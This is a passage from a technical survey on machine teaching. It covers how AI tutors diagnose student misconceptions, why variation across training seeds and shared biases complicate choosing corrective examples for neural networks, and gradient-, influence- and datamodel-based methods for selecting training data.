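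The simulation favours ATOM because ATOM's model of the student is the same model that generates the student's answers. In a harder test with human students, Ross and Andreas recruited participants with some programming experience and gave each ten minutes with a teacher on the machine task. They planted the misconception with a note from a fictional "Dr. Smith" that gave one correct and one incorrect hint, either about the condition or about b. Each teacher taught 110 lessons, five for each of the 22 combinations of target and misconception.

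ATOM and GPT-4 performed about equally well, and both did significantly better than random examples. The whole gain came from participants whose rule had the wrong condition; those with the wrong value of b did not learn significantly faster from either teacher than from random examples. One likely reason is that a wrong b produces a wrong prediction on every input with a defined output, so random examples expose it immediately, whereas a wrong condition may affect only two inputs out of 41.

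Averaged over the lesson, ATOM identified the participants' type 71% of the time and GPT-4 53%. GPT-4 taught people about as well as ATOM, even though its diagnoses were little better than chance. Ross and Andreas suggest that GPT-4 had picked up which examples people find easy. It usually began with small inputs, whereas ATOM began with large ones because they rule out more rules. For a machine that computes x + 7, the output 8 for input 1 fits seven combinations of a and b, while the output −13 for input −20 fits only one. But people have to do harder arithmetic to use the large input. Giving GPT-4 ATOM's diagnosis did no better than using either teacher alone.

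GPT-4 also had help. The researchers replaced its answers with the correct ones, so its own arithmetic mistakes never reached a student.

### Spending a question on diagnosis

ATOM selects every question for what it will teach and uses whatever diagnostic evidence the question also provides. Sometimes it should instead select a question purely to identify the student's type.

Suppose a student has one of two equally likely misconceptions. A lesson aimed at the one the student holds removes it half the time, and a lesson aimed at the other has no effect. The teacher doesn't see whether a lesson worked until the end, but can use a turn to give a quiz that reveals the misconception and teaches nothing.

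| Turns available | Lessons only, split between the two | Quiz first, then lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 5 | 81% | 94% |

With three or more turns, it is better to start with the quiz. ATOM's formula would never select it, because the quiz does not immediately raise the student's belief in the target.

A teacher has to plan several turns ahead to see the quiz's value. Ross and Andreas point to Rafferty and colleagues (2016), who plan sequences of examples using POMDP planning. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the true state directly. In teaching, that hidden state is what the student currently believes. The planner keeps a probability for each possible state and looks for the action with the best expected result over the remaining turns. This is difficult because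 there are so many possible futures to consider. With ten possible questions, three possible answers to each and ten turns, there are 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 600 trillion.

Thompson sampling is a compromise that takes less computation, and *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025) uses it for students who differ in which features they can perceive. The teacher picks a student type at random, according to its current probabilities, and teaches as if the student were that type. In the fraction example, after the answer 3/6, the teacher would treat the student as an addition generaliser nine times out of ten. The occasional lesson for the other type keeps testing the diagnosis, and these lessons become rarer as evidence accumulates.

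A teacher can also learn the balance from experience. In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to tutor simulated students, rewarding it for how much each student improved on a mathematics problem. The students differed in the kind of help they would accept, such as worked steps or a comparison of alternatives, and the teacher had to infer this from their replies. Average student accuracy after tutoring was 48.6% with the untrained model, 52.0% with a model trained on students who had no such preferences, and 69.0% with the model trained on students who did. The inference was easy, though, because a student who rejected an explanation gave a scripted reply that stated what was missing, whereas students with a misconception usually don't know they have one.

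ATOM is also limited to student types defined by hand, so it cannot diagnose a mistake that none of them includes. Its teacher can give only examples, not explanations, and its students can't ask questions. Unlike the people in Shafto and colleagues' experiment, the simulated students infer nothing from the fact that a teacher chose the examples.

### Inferring beliefs from actions

A student's actions, like their answers, can reveal what they believe. Rafferty and colleagues (2015) infer these beliefs by inverse planning, which means working backward from what a person did to the beliefs that would have made it a sensible way to get what they wanted.

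*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests teachers on a task of this kind. A learner moves down a network of points and collects a reward at each. It takes the best route it knows, but it doesn't know all the links between points. The teacher knows all the links, sees the learner take one route, and may reveal one link.

In one example, the learner collects rewards of 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. From the point where it collects the second reward, another link leads to a reward of 3. The learner would have taken that link if it had known about it, so the teacher can be sure that it didn't. Revealing the link raises the total to 6. A different link from the same point leads to a reward of 0. The teacher can't tell whether the learner knows about that link, since it would have ignored it either way, and revealing it gains nothing.

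The ideal teacher in this task gives each link x the value

U(x) = Σ P(T | route) · (V(T with x) − V(T))

where the sum runs over every set of links T that the learner might know, and V is the total reward of the best route through those links. P(T | route) is the probability of T given the observed route. Unlike ATOM, this teacher doesn't commit to the single most probable diagnosis. It averages the benefit of a link over all of them.

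Harootonian and colleagues ran the task on 12 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most scored close to the ideal teacher, and the ideal teacher's formula predicted most models' choices better than simple habits did, such as pointing to the largest rewards. People fell into two groups, one close to the ideal teacher and one that relied on such habits.

These scores don't prove that the models infer what a learner knows. Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could make the same choices by learning a direct mapping from routes to good advice. In a second experiment, the models first had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know. They marked sensible ones, but this step did not reliably improve their teaching, whereas it had improved people's. The task is also simpler than diagnosing a wrong rule, since the learner only lacks information and the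 teacher gets just one turn.

### How well newer language models diagnose misconceptions

Results from school mathematics are less encouraging. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) used multiple-choice questions for which teachers had labelled the misconception behind many of the wrong answers. A language model was given a question and a wrong answer and described the likely misconception. A program then ranked all 2,587 labelled misconceptions by similarity to that description. The score was 1 if the correct misconception ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second and so on, with 0 beyond 25th. GPT-4o averaged 0.259 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.271, although GPT-4.1 could answer 92.4% of the questions correctly. Some of the misses may come from the ranking program rather than the model's diagnosis.

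The same paper offers a way to train a diagnostician without hand-made student types. A model invents a wrong answer to a question, proposes a misconception that would explain it, and then simulates a student with that misconception. If the simulated student gives the same wrong answer, the example counts for more in further training. For the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, the wrong answer 17 suggests a student who takes the range to be the largest number, and the simulated student also answers 17. The method improved a small model's diagnosis score from 0.178 to 0.204.

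Choosing a critical example also requires predicting what the student's rule will produce on a new problem. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) encodes 101 documented misconceptions as small programs that generate a student's wrong answer to any suitable problem. For example, a student with one of these misconceptions computes √(8² + 25) as 8 + 5 = 13. Asked for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north, this student would answer 11. Nine language models solved 66% of such problems correctly, but after seeing one example of a student's mistake, they predicted the student's next answer only 40% of the time when the new problem had a different form. Showing the models the student's steps as well as the answer improved predictions by 3 to 15 percentage points.

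For the three largest models in the test, a written description of the misconception did not help on average. They correctly predicted 49.3% of the answers when given an example and 47.5% when given the description. The models therefore have difficulty applying a wrong rule consistently, as well as identifying it.

This line of work goes back to BUGGY, a 1978 system by Brown and Burton that represented a pupil's errors as small changes to a correct procedure and could generate diagnostic tests from them. For example, a pupil might borrow in subtraction without reducing the next digit. A teacher can't detect this error from 568 − 526, because the problem needs no borrowing and the pupil correctly gets 42. On 561 − 526, the pupil gets 45 instead of 35.

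Even an accurate diagnosis may not improve a language model's teaching. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The best model picked the right misconception from 55 options in 54.5% of cases, compared with about 2% for random guessing. The researchers then had the models tutor simulated students, and told some tutors the student's true misconception and others a deliberately wrong one. The two groups of students did about equally well on a follow-up problem. The tutors could give explanations as well as examples, and a clear explanation of the correct method may help whatever the mistake was. This could also explain GPT-4's success with people it had misdiagnosed. But the simulated students were also language models, which may be easier to correct than children.

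An earlier test, *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025), found little adaptation of any kind. It removed parts of the tutoring context, such as the student's errors, and checked whether the model's response changed. Of Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o, only Llama3-70B responded significantly differently when the errors were removed.

Agreement among several models doesn't show that their diagnosis of a student is correct. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared models' diagnoses of tutoring dialogues with a human reference. The models agreed with one another but shared a bias towards finding gaps in understanding, even where the dialogue didn't support any diagnosis. They diagnosed a gap in understanding in 61% of the cases that were really slips in carrying out a procedure, though this figure comes from only six dialogue items.

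None of these studies reruns ADAPT, so there is no newer figure to compare with GPT-4's 53%. That test used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and results on the route task suggest that later models would choose better examples when the possible gaps are few and clearly defined. The scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open models show that diagnosing real misconceptions in mathematics remained difficult well after GPT-4. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better than any of these. The two studies that score a diagnosis directly also rely on a fixed list of misconceptions, 55 in one and 2,587 in the other. If a student's mistake is missing from the list, the model would be marked wrong however well it described the mistake.

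## Why does this method not carry over directly to neural networks?

ATOM used a list of the rules its students could hold, a prior over those rules and a formula for how an example changes a student. A trainer with a neural network has neither the list nor the prior. The trainer does have a formula for how an example changes the network's weights, but the effect of those changes on the network's rule is hard to predict.

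### A learner that could hold any rule

If a learner can adopt any yes/no function of its inputs, the only teaching set is every input with its label. This is why the earlier learner with ten features needed all 1,024 kinds of picture. To prove this, let h be the target rule and let D be a set of correctly labelled examples that leaves out some input x. Let g be the rule that differs from h only at x. The learner could hold g, and g agrees with every example in D, so D does not single out h.

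Eight yes/no features give 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs and 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible functions, so the teacher must label all 256 inputs to single out the correct one. Each label halves the number of functions that fit the labels so far, but exactly half of those left output yes on any unlabeled input. After 200 labels, a learner that picks one of the remaining functions at random will therefore get 28 of the other 56 inputs wrong on average, the same as by guessing, whichever 200 inputs the teacher chose.

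Neural networks can represent all 2²⁵⁶ of these functions. A network can have one internal unit for each of the 256 inputs, which switches on only for that input, and an output that answers yes when any unit connected to it is on. Connecting the output to a different set of units gives a different function. For pictures, even the inputs are too many to list, because a grid of 28 by 28 black or white pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ patterns, or about 10²³⁶.

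Still, a few examples do sometimes correct a network, even though they rule out only a tiny share of the rules it could represent. Its inductive bias keeps it from adopting the other unintended rules. The teacher therefore needs to exclude only the unintended rules that the network would otherwise adopt, but has to know which ones those are.

The exception is a problem small enough for the training data to cover all of it. *Design principles for stable and generalizable data-driven discretizations* (2026) gives an example with networks that compute how a wave moves. Two networks trained on step-shaped waves from different starting weights behaved differently on a smooth wave, because the steps had left part of the input range unconstrained. Training on smooth waves covered the whole range and gave stable results. That range fits on a single diagram, but the inputs to an image classifier or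 a language model do not.

### A bias that nobody has written down

Ross and Andreas wrote down the priors of their simulated students. A network's preferences among rules come from its architecture, training procedure, starting weights and pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data. AISI also lists regularisation, which penalises some weight settings, and the way a program cuts text into pieces before the network receives it. Nobody can calculate from these factors how likely a network is to adopt a given rule.

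A trainer could instead try to measure the preferences by training many copies that differ only in their random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the data and the design determined the rule, all the copies would learn the same one.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran this test on 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On sentences like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tried pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where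 the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would have given 50%.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later analysis of the same models found that the ones that handled such pairs relatively well lie in a separate basin from the ones that failed. A basin is a region of weight settings with low loss, surrounded by settings with higher loss. The training data gave no reason to prefer either basin.

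D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, which scored an average of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

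Comparing how copies of a model trained with different random seeds fail helps identify the cause of a failure. Some skin-lesion photographs show surgical ink around lesions that a doctor had already judged suspicious. Relying on the ink improves accuracy on such data, so D'Amour and colleagues would expect every copy to learn to do so and to fail in the same way when the ink is absent. If the copies fail in different ways, the training data was compatible with more than one rule, and the seed determined which one each copy learned.

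Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found the same variation in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025). They trained 270 small Transformers to label strings of brackets "yes" or "no". Each "yes" string in training was properly nested, like (()), and each "no" string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like (((. The rules "yes if nested" and "yes if the numbers are equal" both fit these data. The critical examples are strings like ))((, which have equal numbers but are not nested.

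All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the familiar kinds. On the critical strings, 66 always followed the "equal numbers" rule and 28 followed the "nested" rule at least 90% of the time. The number of layers and the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, most influenced which rule a network followed. But in the most extreme cases, changing only the random starting weights or only the random order of the data shifted accuracy on the critical strings by more than 90 percentage points.

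Pretraining adds another source of chance. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each network to compute the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. The four cities in a training question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Most networks learned this well, with a median accuracy of 89% on new questions of the same kind. On questions that mixed cities from the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks had nearly the same loss at the end of pretraining. The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, except for networks near the borderline between success and failure.

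Real language models showed a smaller spread in the same study. Ten public versions of Pythia-410M differ only in their pretraining seed. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, they answered between 30% and 54% of questions that required combining two facts.

There is also evidence that results are stable across seeds. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on worked mathematics solutions with three seeds. Scores on nine benchmarks fell and recovered in the same pattern in all three runs. At the last checkpoint, the runs averaged 90.6% on a mathematics test, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and 58.2% on a test of following instructions, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The second result is more interesting because the training data did not teach that skill. But all three runs started from the same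 pretrained weights. None of the benchmarks was built to separate two rules that both fit the training data, and BERT's scores on ordinary tests were stable too.

Larger models aren't necessarily more stable from one training run to the next. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. After removing the estimated variation due to the finite test set, the standard deviation of ordinary test scores was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. There is little evidence for today's largest models because comparisons across seeds are expensive and therefore rare, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes.

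A trainer who already has the network can test that copy and ignore the others. The variation between seeds matters more if the trainer wants to prepare corrective data before training or reuse it on the next model. The problem is then like teaching a class. Zhu and colleagues point out that a single teaching set cannot in general teach every student perfectly, even if the teacher knows exactly how each one learns. The teacher can choose the set that is best for the worst student or the set that is best on average. A trainer preparing data for unknown seeds has the same two options, but doesn't know how each network will learn.

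### Two networks with the same rule can respond differently

In the simplest teaching theory, the only thing the teacher needs to know about the learner is which rules still fit the examples shown so far. How a neural network changes when trained on an example depends on its weights, and many different weight settings compute the same rule, so knowing the rule is not enough to predict the change.

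A small extension of the animal and grass learner shows why this matters. Let the score be w₁·w₂·a + w₃·w₄·g, where a and g are as before and the w's are the weights. Network A has the weights 1, 1, 4 and ¼. Network B has 4, ¼, 1 and 1. Both compute a + g, so they give the same score to every picture.

Now the trainer shows both networks a picture with an animal and grass, which they score at 2, and sets the target at 3. With squared error as the loss, gradient descent changes each weight by

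step size × (target − score) × the other weight in its pair

With a step size of 0.05, network A's w₁ and w₂ both rise from 1 to 1.05. w₃ rises only from 4 to 4.0125, but w₄ rises from 0.25 to 0.45 because w₃, the other weight in its pair, is large.

| Score for | Both networks before | Network A after | Network B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and grass | 2 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Animal only | 1 | 1.10 | 1.81 |
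| Grass only | 1 | 1.81 | 1.10 |

Both networks have learned the example about equally well, but network A has learned mostly that grass counts, and network B mostly that animals count. A teacher who had tested both on every possible picture before they learned the example would have found no difference between them.

Yang and Park report something similar in trained networks. They trained a poor network to imitate the predictions of one of their best networks on the pretraining text. The two networks' top predictions then matched in 83% to 84% of cases, up from 81%, but after fine-tuning the poor network still scored only 7% on the mixed questions. When they instead trained it to copy the internal activity of one of the good network's layers, and continued this during fine-tuning, its score rose to nearly 30%. The two networks' predictions never matched completely, so this is weaker evidence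 than the worked example, but it also suggests that observing a network's answers may not be enough to tell how it will respond to corrective data.

Order matters for the same reason. The first example changes the weights and so changes the effect of the second. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the teacher of such a learner choose a sequence of examples instead of a set. In the experiment with brackets, networks with the same shuffle seed received the same strings in the same order, and changing only the shuffle could lead a network to learn a different rule. Yang and Park recombined the starting weights of ten networks with one another's data orders and found that a network's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with another order.

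The timing of an example can matter as well as its content. Yang and Park pretrained some networks without any statement linking a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, then supplied such statements afterwards. In all 25 runs, accuracy on the mixed angle questions stayed at or below the level they count as failure, whereas 62 of the 278 networks that had received these statements from the beginning exceeded it. So examples that supply exactly the missing information may fail if they come after the network has organised what it knows in a different way. More generally, K blocks of training data can be arranged in K! orders, or about 3.6 million for ten blocks, and AISI lists how much the final behaviour varies across these orders as an open problem.

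A network's response can still be known in principle, because the trainer has the weights, the loss and the step size, which Zhu and colleagues say are what a teacher needs to know about a learner that follows gradients. The obstacle is the amount of computation. In general, the only exact way to find out what a sequence of examples does to a network is to train a copy on it, and ten examples from a pool of 1,000 make about 10³⁰ sequences. The next section covers approximations that use the network's gradients.

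### Would a short list of plausible rules be enough?

A defender of machine teaching could still find the method useful despite all this. Networks may be able to represent any function, but training appears to favour simple ones, and pretraining gives a network features that people also use. If so, a network will rarely learn any of the strange alternative rules in the proof, and a teacher with a short list of plausible rules can choose examples much as before.

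The tests of BERT support this reply. Before running them, the researchers had guessed three simple rules. One was that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, and the other two were narrower versions of it. The 100 copies were right 96% to 99% of the time on average where these rules give the right answer, but only 28%, 5% and 13% of the time where the rules give the wrong one. Three guesses were therefore enough to predict most of the mistakes on these sentences. On ordinary sentences, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

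The bracket networks also clustered around a few recognisable rules, although in principle they could have answered the critical strings in countless ways. Networks from different seeds can also have similar internals. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared small language models from four seeds and found that they shared most of their large-scale structure.

Some evidence suggests that good features make the intended rule easier to reach. When Yang and Park fed the true coordinates of each city into their networks, accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Scrambled coordinates left it at 17%. With the right features, training on unmixed questions was enough. But pretraining alone seldom produced such features, since only 15 of the 278 networks reached even 30% accuracy.

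Simplicity does not help the trainer when the simpler rule is the unintended one. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor", but BERT treated the first sentence in such pairs as implying the second. None of the 100 copies of BERT got more than 4% of these passive sentences right, so pretraining on a large amount of English had not led any of them to the intended rule. The trainer can at least plan for a mistake this consistent, because the same kind of critical example applies to every copy.

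A teacher also can't easily tell in advance which rule is simpler for a given network. Weight decay should favour simple rules. In the bracket task, it pushed networks with one or three layers towards "equal numbers" and networks with two layers towards "nested". A teacher who ranked the two rules by the length of their descriptions would have been wrong about some of these networks.

The list can also omit the rule that the network follows. Li and colleagues designed their task around two rules, but eighteen networks followed a third. On the critical strings, these networks used only the first symbol, answering yes if it was an opening bracket and no if it was a closing one.

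| String | "Nested" | "Equal numbers" | "First symbol" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()), a kind seen in training | yes | yes | yes |
| (((), a kind seen in training | no | no | yes |
|)(, critical | no | yes | yes |
| ))((, critical | no | yes | no |

A careful teacher would have crossed "first symbol" off the list, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the "no" strings in training. But the 18 networks labelled the familiar kinds of string correctly and used the first symbol only on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule was left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only where the training data required. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay.

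Suppose the trainer wants the network to learn "nested", lists only that rule and "equal numbers", and picks ))(( as the critical example. That string contradicts "equal numbers", but a network that goes by the first symbol already answers it correctly. Correcting that network requires a string that starts with ( but isn't nested, such as ())(.

Many of the other networks did not closely match any rule on the list. By one of Li and colleagues' measures, 53% of the 270 networks settled on "nested" or "equal numbers", meaning that their accuracy on the critical strings stayed above 80% or below 20%. The 18 first-symbol networks make up another 7%. For the remaining 40% or so, even a list of all three rules would not have reliably predicted the next answer. The task had only two symbols and strings of at most 40 characters. For a language model, the trainer would have to get the list from the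 network's own behaviour or internals, which a later section covers.

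## Can corrective examples be chosen from a network's gradients?

Training a copy of the network on every candidate sequence takes too much compute, but a trainer can estimate an example's effect without training on it, because the gradient of the loss on that example gives the direction in which one training step would move the weights. A trainer who knows where the weights should end up can pick the example whose step leads closest to that point. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a selection rule.

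### One step at a time

Let θ be the student's current weights, θ* the target weights, η the step size and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss on a candidate example. One step of gradient descent gives the student the weights θ − η∇ℓ. Expanding the squared distance between these and the target gives

‖θ − η∇ℓ − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² + η²‖∇ℓ‖² − 2η⟨θ − θ*, ∇ℓ⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The first term on the right is the same for every example, so the teacher picks the example with the smallest value of

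η² · ‖∇ℓ‖² − 2η · ⟨θ − θ*, ∇ℓ⟩

Liu and colleagues call ‖∇ℓ‖² the difficulty of an example. It doesn't depend on the target weights θ*. For inputs of equal length and the squared or logistic loss, it increases with the student's error on the example. They call ⟨θ − θ*, ∇ℓ⟩ the usefulness of the example, which is large when a step on the example would move the student's weights a long way towards θ*. The teacher selects for high usefulness and low difficulty.

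A student with a single weight shows why the teacher should avoid difficult examples. The student predicts θx, the right answer is θ*x, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is x²(θ − θ*), so one step of size η multiplies the student's error θ − θ* by 1 − ηx². With η = 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the examples compare as follows.

| x² | Difficulty | Usefulness | Error after one step |
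|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | −1 |

Each example with x = 1 removes 10% of the remaining error, so a teacher who can't use larger values needs 44 examples to bring the error below 1% of its starting value. A single example with x² = 10 removes all the error. With x² = 20, the student overshoots the target and ends up equally far away on the other side.

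The balance between the two terms shifts during teaching. Gradients are usually large at first, so the squared term matters most and the teacher tends to choose easy examples. Near the target, the gradients shrink and their squares shrink faster, so the teacher tends to choose useful examples even if they are difficult. Liu and colleagues saw this shift when they taught a classifier to distinguish handwritten digits. In other tests on artificial data, students that received the teacher's examples in the chosen order learned faster than those that received the same examples in random order.

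The method is greedy, since it looks only one step ahead. But Liu and colleagues prove that for several common losses, a teacher who can invent any example up to a certain size needs only on the order of log(1/ε) examples to bring the student within ε of the target.

A teacher limited to a fixed pool of examples has less power. If the teacher may combine and rescale the examples in the pool, the proof still holds, but only if some combination of them equals the gap between the student's starting weights and the target. The animal and grass problem fails this condition. Take a learner that gives each picture the score u·a + v·g, aims for 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, and starts from u = v = 0. Training on the original pictures takes it to u = v = ½. The rule "animal" is u = 1, v = 0, so u has to rise by ½ and v has to fall by ½, but the original pictures can only move both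 by the same amount. The teacher can use gradients to choose among critical examples, but not to make up for a pool that has none.

### When nobody has the target weights

The largest networks in these experiments had 6, 9 and 12 convolutional layers and classified small photographs into ten classes, with 83.5% to 87.2% accuracy. Liu and colleagues taught only the final layer of the 6-layer network. For some teachers, the target was the final layer the same network had already learned in ordinary training. Teaching was much faster than ordinary training and sometimes reached slightly better test accuracy.

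A trainer correcting a network has no such target, since a trainer who already had the corrected weights could simply use them. Distance to a particular set of weights is also a poor measure of what is wrong with a network, because many sets of weights compute the same rule. Networks A and B in the previous section scored every picture identically, yet the squared distance between their weights (1, 1, 4, ¼ and 4, ¼, 1, 1) is about 19, so a teacher aiming at B's weights would treat A as badly wrong.

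Liu and colleagues offer two teachers that need less information. The surrogate teacher uses only the student's outputs. It estimates an example's usefulness as the student's loss on it minus the target's loss. For losses that are convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights, this estimate never exceeds the true usefulness. In the one-weight problem it is exactly half the true usefulness, so the surrogate teacher picks x² = 5 instead of 10 and halves the error at each step. It needs seven examples to bring the error below 1%, while the fully informed teacher needs one. If the target rule answers every example correctly, its loss is zero, so computing the estimate requires only the right answers and the student's outputs. But the loss of a network with several layers isn't convex in its weights, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to stay at or below the true usefulness.

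The imitation teacher keeps its own model and adjusts it until the model's outputs match the student's. It then chooses examples as if that model were the student. On the handwritten digits, it taught nearly as fast as the teacher with full information, but it still needs a target for its own model.

Yang and Baba (2020), in *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers*, remove even that requirement. Their students sit regular exams, and the method assumes that each student's weights equal the true weights plus random noise. It jointly estimates the true weights and every student's weights from the exam answers, then applies Liu and colleagues' selection rule to the estimates. In simulations with groups of ten students, this helped weak students most, provided the group contained some good ones. In one of the wine-quality settings, it made the best students worse, apparently because some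 of the estimated answers were wrong. The noise assumption would fail for a mistake that all the students share. All 100 copies of BERT misjudged the passive sentences described in the previous section, so a method that inferred the truth from their answers would have treated the wrong answers as correct.

Cao and Tsang (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching*, consider a student whose weights the teacher cannot see. They replace the distance between weights with a distance between datasets, and repeatedly halve the training data to find a small representative subset. This can reduce the number of examples needed for teaching, but it assumes that the whole dataset would teach the right rule. For example, if the dataset contains only cows in meadows and empty car parks, no subset of it will include a cow on a road.

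### Aiming at a behaviour instead

A trainer who has no target weights can often still measure whether the network behaves as intended. Let Φ(θ) be a score for the behaviour, such as the average log-probability of the right answer on a set of critical examples. After one step on a candidate example, the score is approximately

Φ(θ − η∇ℓ) ≈ Φ(θ) − η⟨∇Φ, ∇ℓ⟩

where ∇Φ is the gradient of the behaviour score. The estimated effect of an example is therefore a product of two gradients. If the step that lowers the loss on the example points in a direction that raises the behaviour score, training on the example should help. The trainer computes ∇Φ once and compares it with the gradient of every candidate.

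In the animal and grass problem, the learner with u = v = ½ gives an empty meadow the score v = 0.5, but the right answer is 0. With a step size of 0.1, one step on an empty meadow labelled "no" lowers that score by 0.05. One step on a picture of a cow on a bare road doesn't change it, because the picture contains no grass and its gradient affects only u. A trainer who ranked pictures by this estimate would consider the cow picture useless for correcting the meadow's score.

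The estimate is accurate for a single step but not for a whole training run. A step on the cow on the road raises u from 0.5 to 0.55. The learner's score for a cow in a meadow is now 1.05, which is too high, so the next step on such a picture lowers both u and v by 0.005. If training continues on the original pictures plus the cow on the road, it ends at u = 1 and v = 0, the intended rule. The cow on the road corrects the answer to the empty meadow by changing the updates that the other training examples produce, which a one-step estimate leaves out.

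### Influence functions

Influence functions are an older tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to machine-learning predictions in 2017. They estimate the effect of an example on a completed training run. Suppose training has reached the minimum of the average loss, and the trainer now adds the loss on one example with a small extra weight ε. The minimum shifts, and the behaviour score changes at the rate

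dΦ/dε = −⟨∇Φ, H⁻¹∇ℓ⟩

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. H⁻¹ replaces the step size used in the one-step estimate, so the weights move far in directions where the existing data barely constrain them and only a little where the loss curves sharply. Setting ε = −1/n estimates the effect of removing one of n examples.

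The formula is exact only for infinitely small changes. If a learner estimates the average of ten numbers and the trainer removes one, the formula predicts a change 10% smaller than the true one. If the trainer removes five, the five predictions add up to only half the true change.

Unintended rules cause a more serious problem. In the original animal and grass data, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small number to the diagonal of H before inverting it. The table compares estimates of the effect of adding one picture of the cow on the road for every 100 training pictures (ε = 0.01).

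| Method | Change in the score for an empty meadow |
|---|---|
| One step | 0 |
| One step on the cow on the road, one on a cow in a meadow | −0.005 |
| Influence function, damping 0.1 | −0.02 |
| Influence function, damping 0.01 | −0.25 |
| Influence function, damping 0.001 | −2.5 |
| Training to completion | −0.5 |

The influence function has the right sign in each case, but the size of its estimate depends almost entirely on the damping. The same dependence arises whenever two rules fit the training data equally well and a path of equally good weights connects them, because the curvature along that path is zero. To replace one rule with the other, a trainer needs to move the weights along this path, where the formula is least reliable.

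H is also very large, with 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights, so practical methods approximate it, drop it and use the product of two gradients, or avoid it by sampling. A Bayesian version by Kreer and colleagues (2025) samples many weight settings near the trained one and measures how the behaviour and the loss on an example vary together across them.

### Predicting behaviour from which examples were included

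A trainer can also estimate these effects without gradients, by training many copies of the network on random subsets of the data. The trainer then fits a formula that predicts the behaviour of each copy from the examples it received:

predicted Φ = c + Σ τᵢ · (1 if example i was included, 0 if not)

The coefficient τᵢ is the attribution score of example i. Ilyas and colleagues (2022) call such a formula a datamodel. It captures the effect of complete training runs, including indirect effects like that of the cow on the road, but each subset requires a training run.

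Adding up examples' scores assumes that their effects don't overlap. In the animal and grass problem, suppose the training set always contains cows in meadows and may also contain the cow on the road, the empty meadow, both or neither. After training, the network's score for an empty meadow is 0.5 with neither picture and 0 in the other three cases. The best-fitting additive formula starts from 0.375 and subtracts 0.25 for each of the two pictures included, so it predicts 0.125 with one picture and −0.125 with both. Either picture alone lowers the score by the full 0.5, but the formula attributes only half of that drop to each.

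In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) mention using scores of this kind to select training data and detect mislabelled examples. Scores can also be used to remove data. A debiasing method called D3M (Data Debiasing with Datamodels) estimates how each training example affects accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, deletes the most harmful examples and trains the model again.

### Generating data with attribution scores as rewards

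Instead of selecting from a pool, a trainer can use attribution scores to train a second model that writes the examples. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, call their version of this dataset policy gradient. One round works as follows:

1. A language model, the generator, writes a batch of texts. In all the experiments its instruction was to rephrase Wikipedia articles.
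2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on these texts, each counted with an example weight of 1.
3. A program scores the trained copy's behaviour and works backwards through every training step to find how the score would change if each text counted slightly more. These derivatives are called metagradients.
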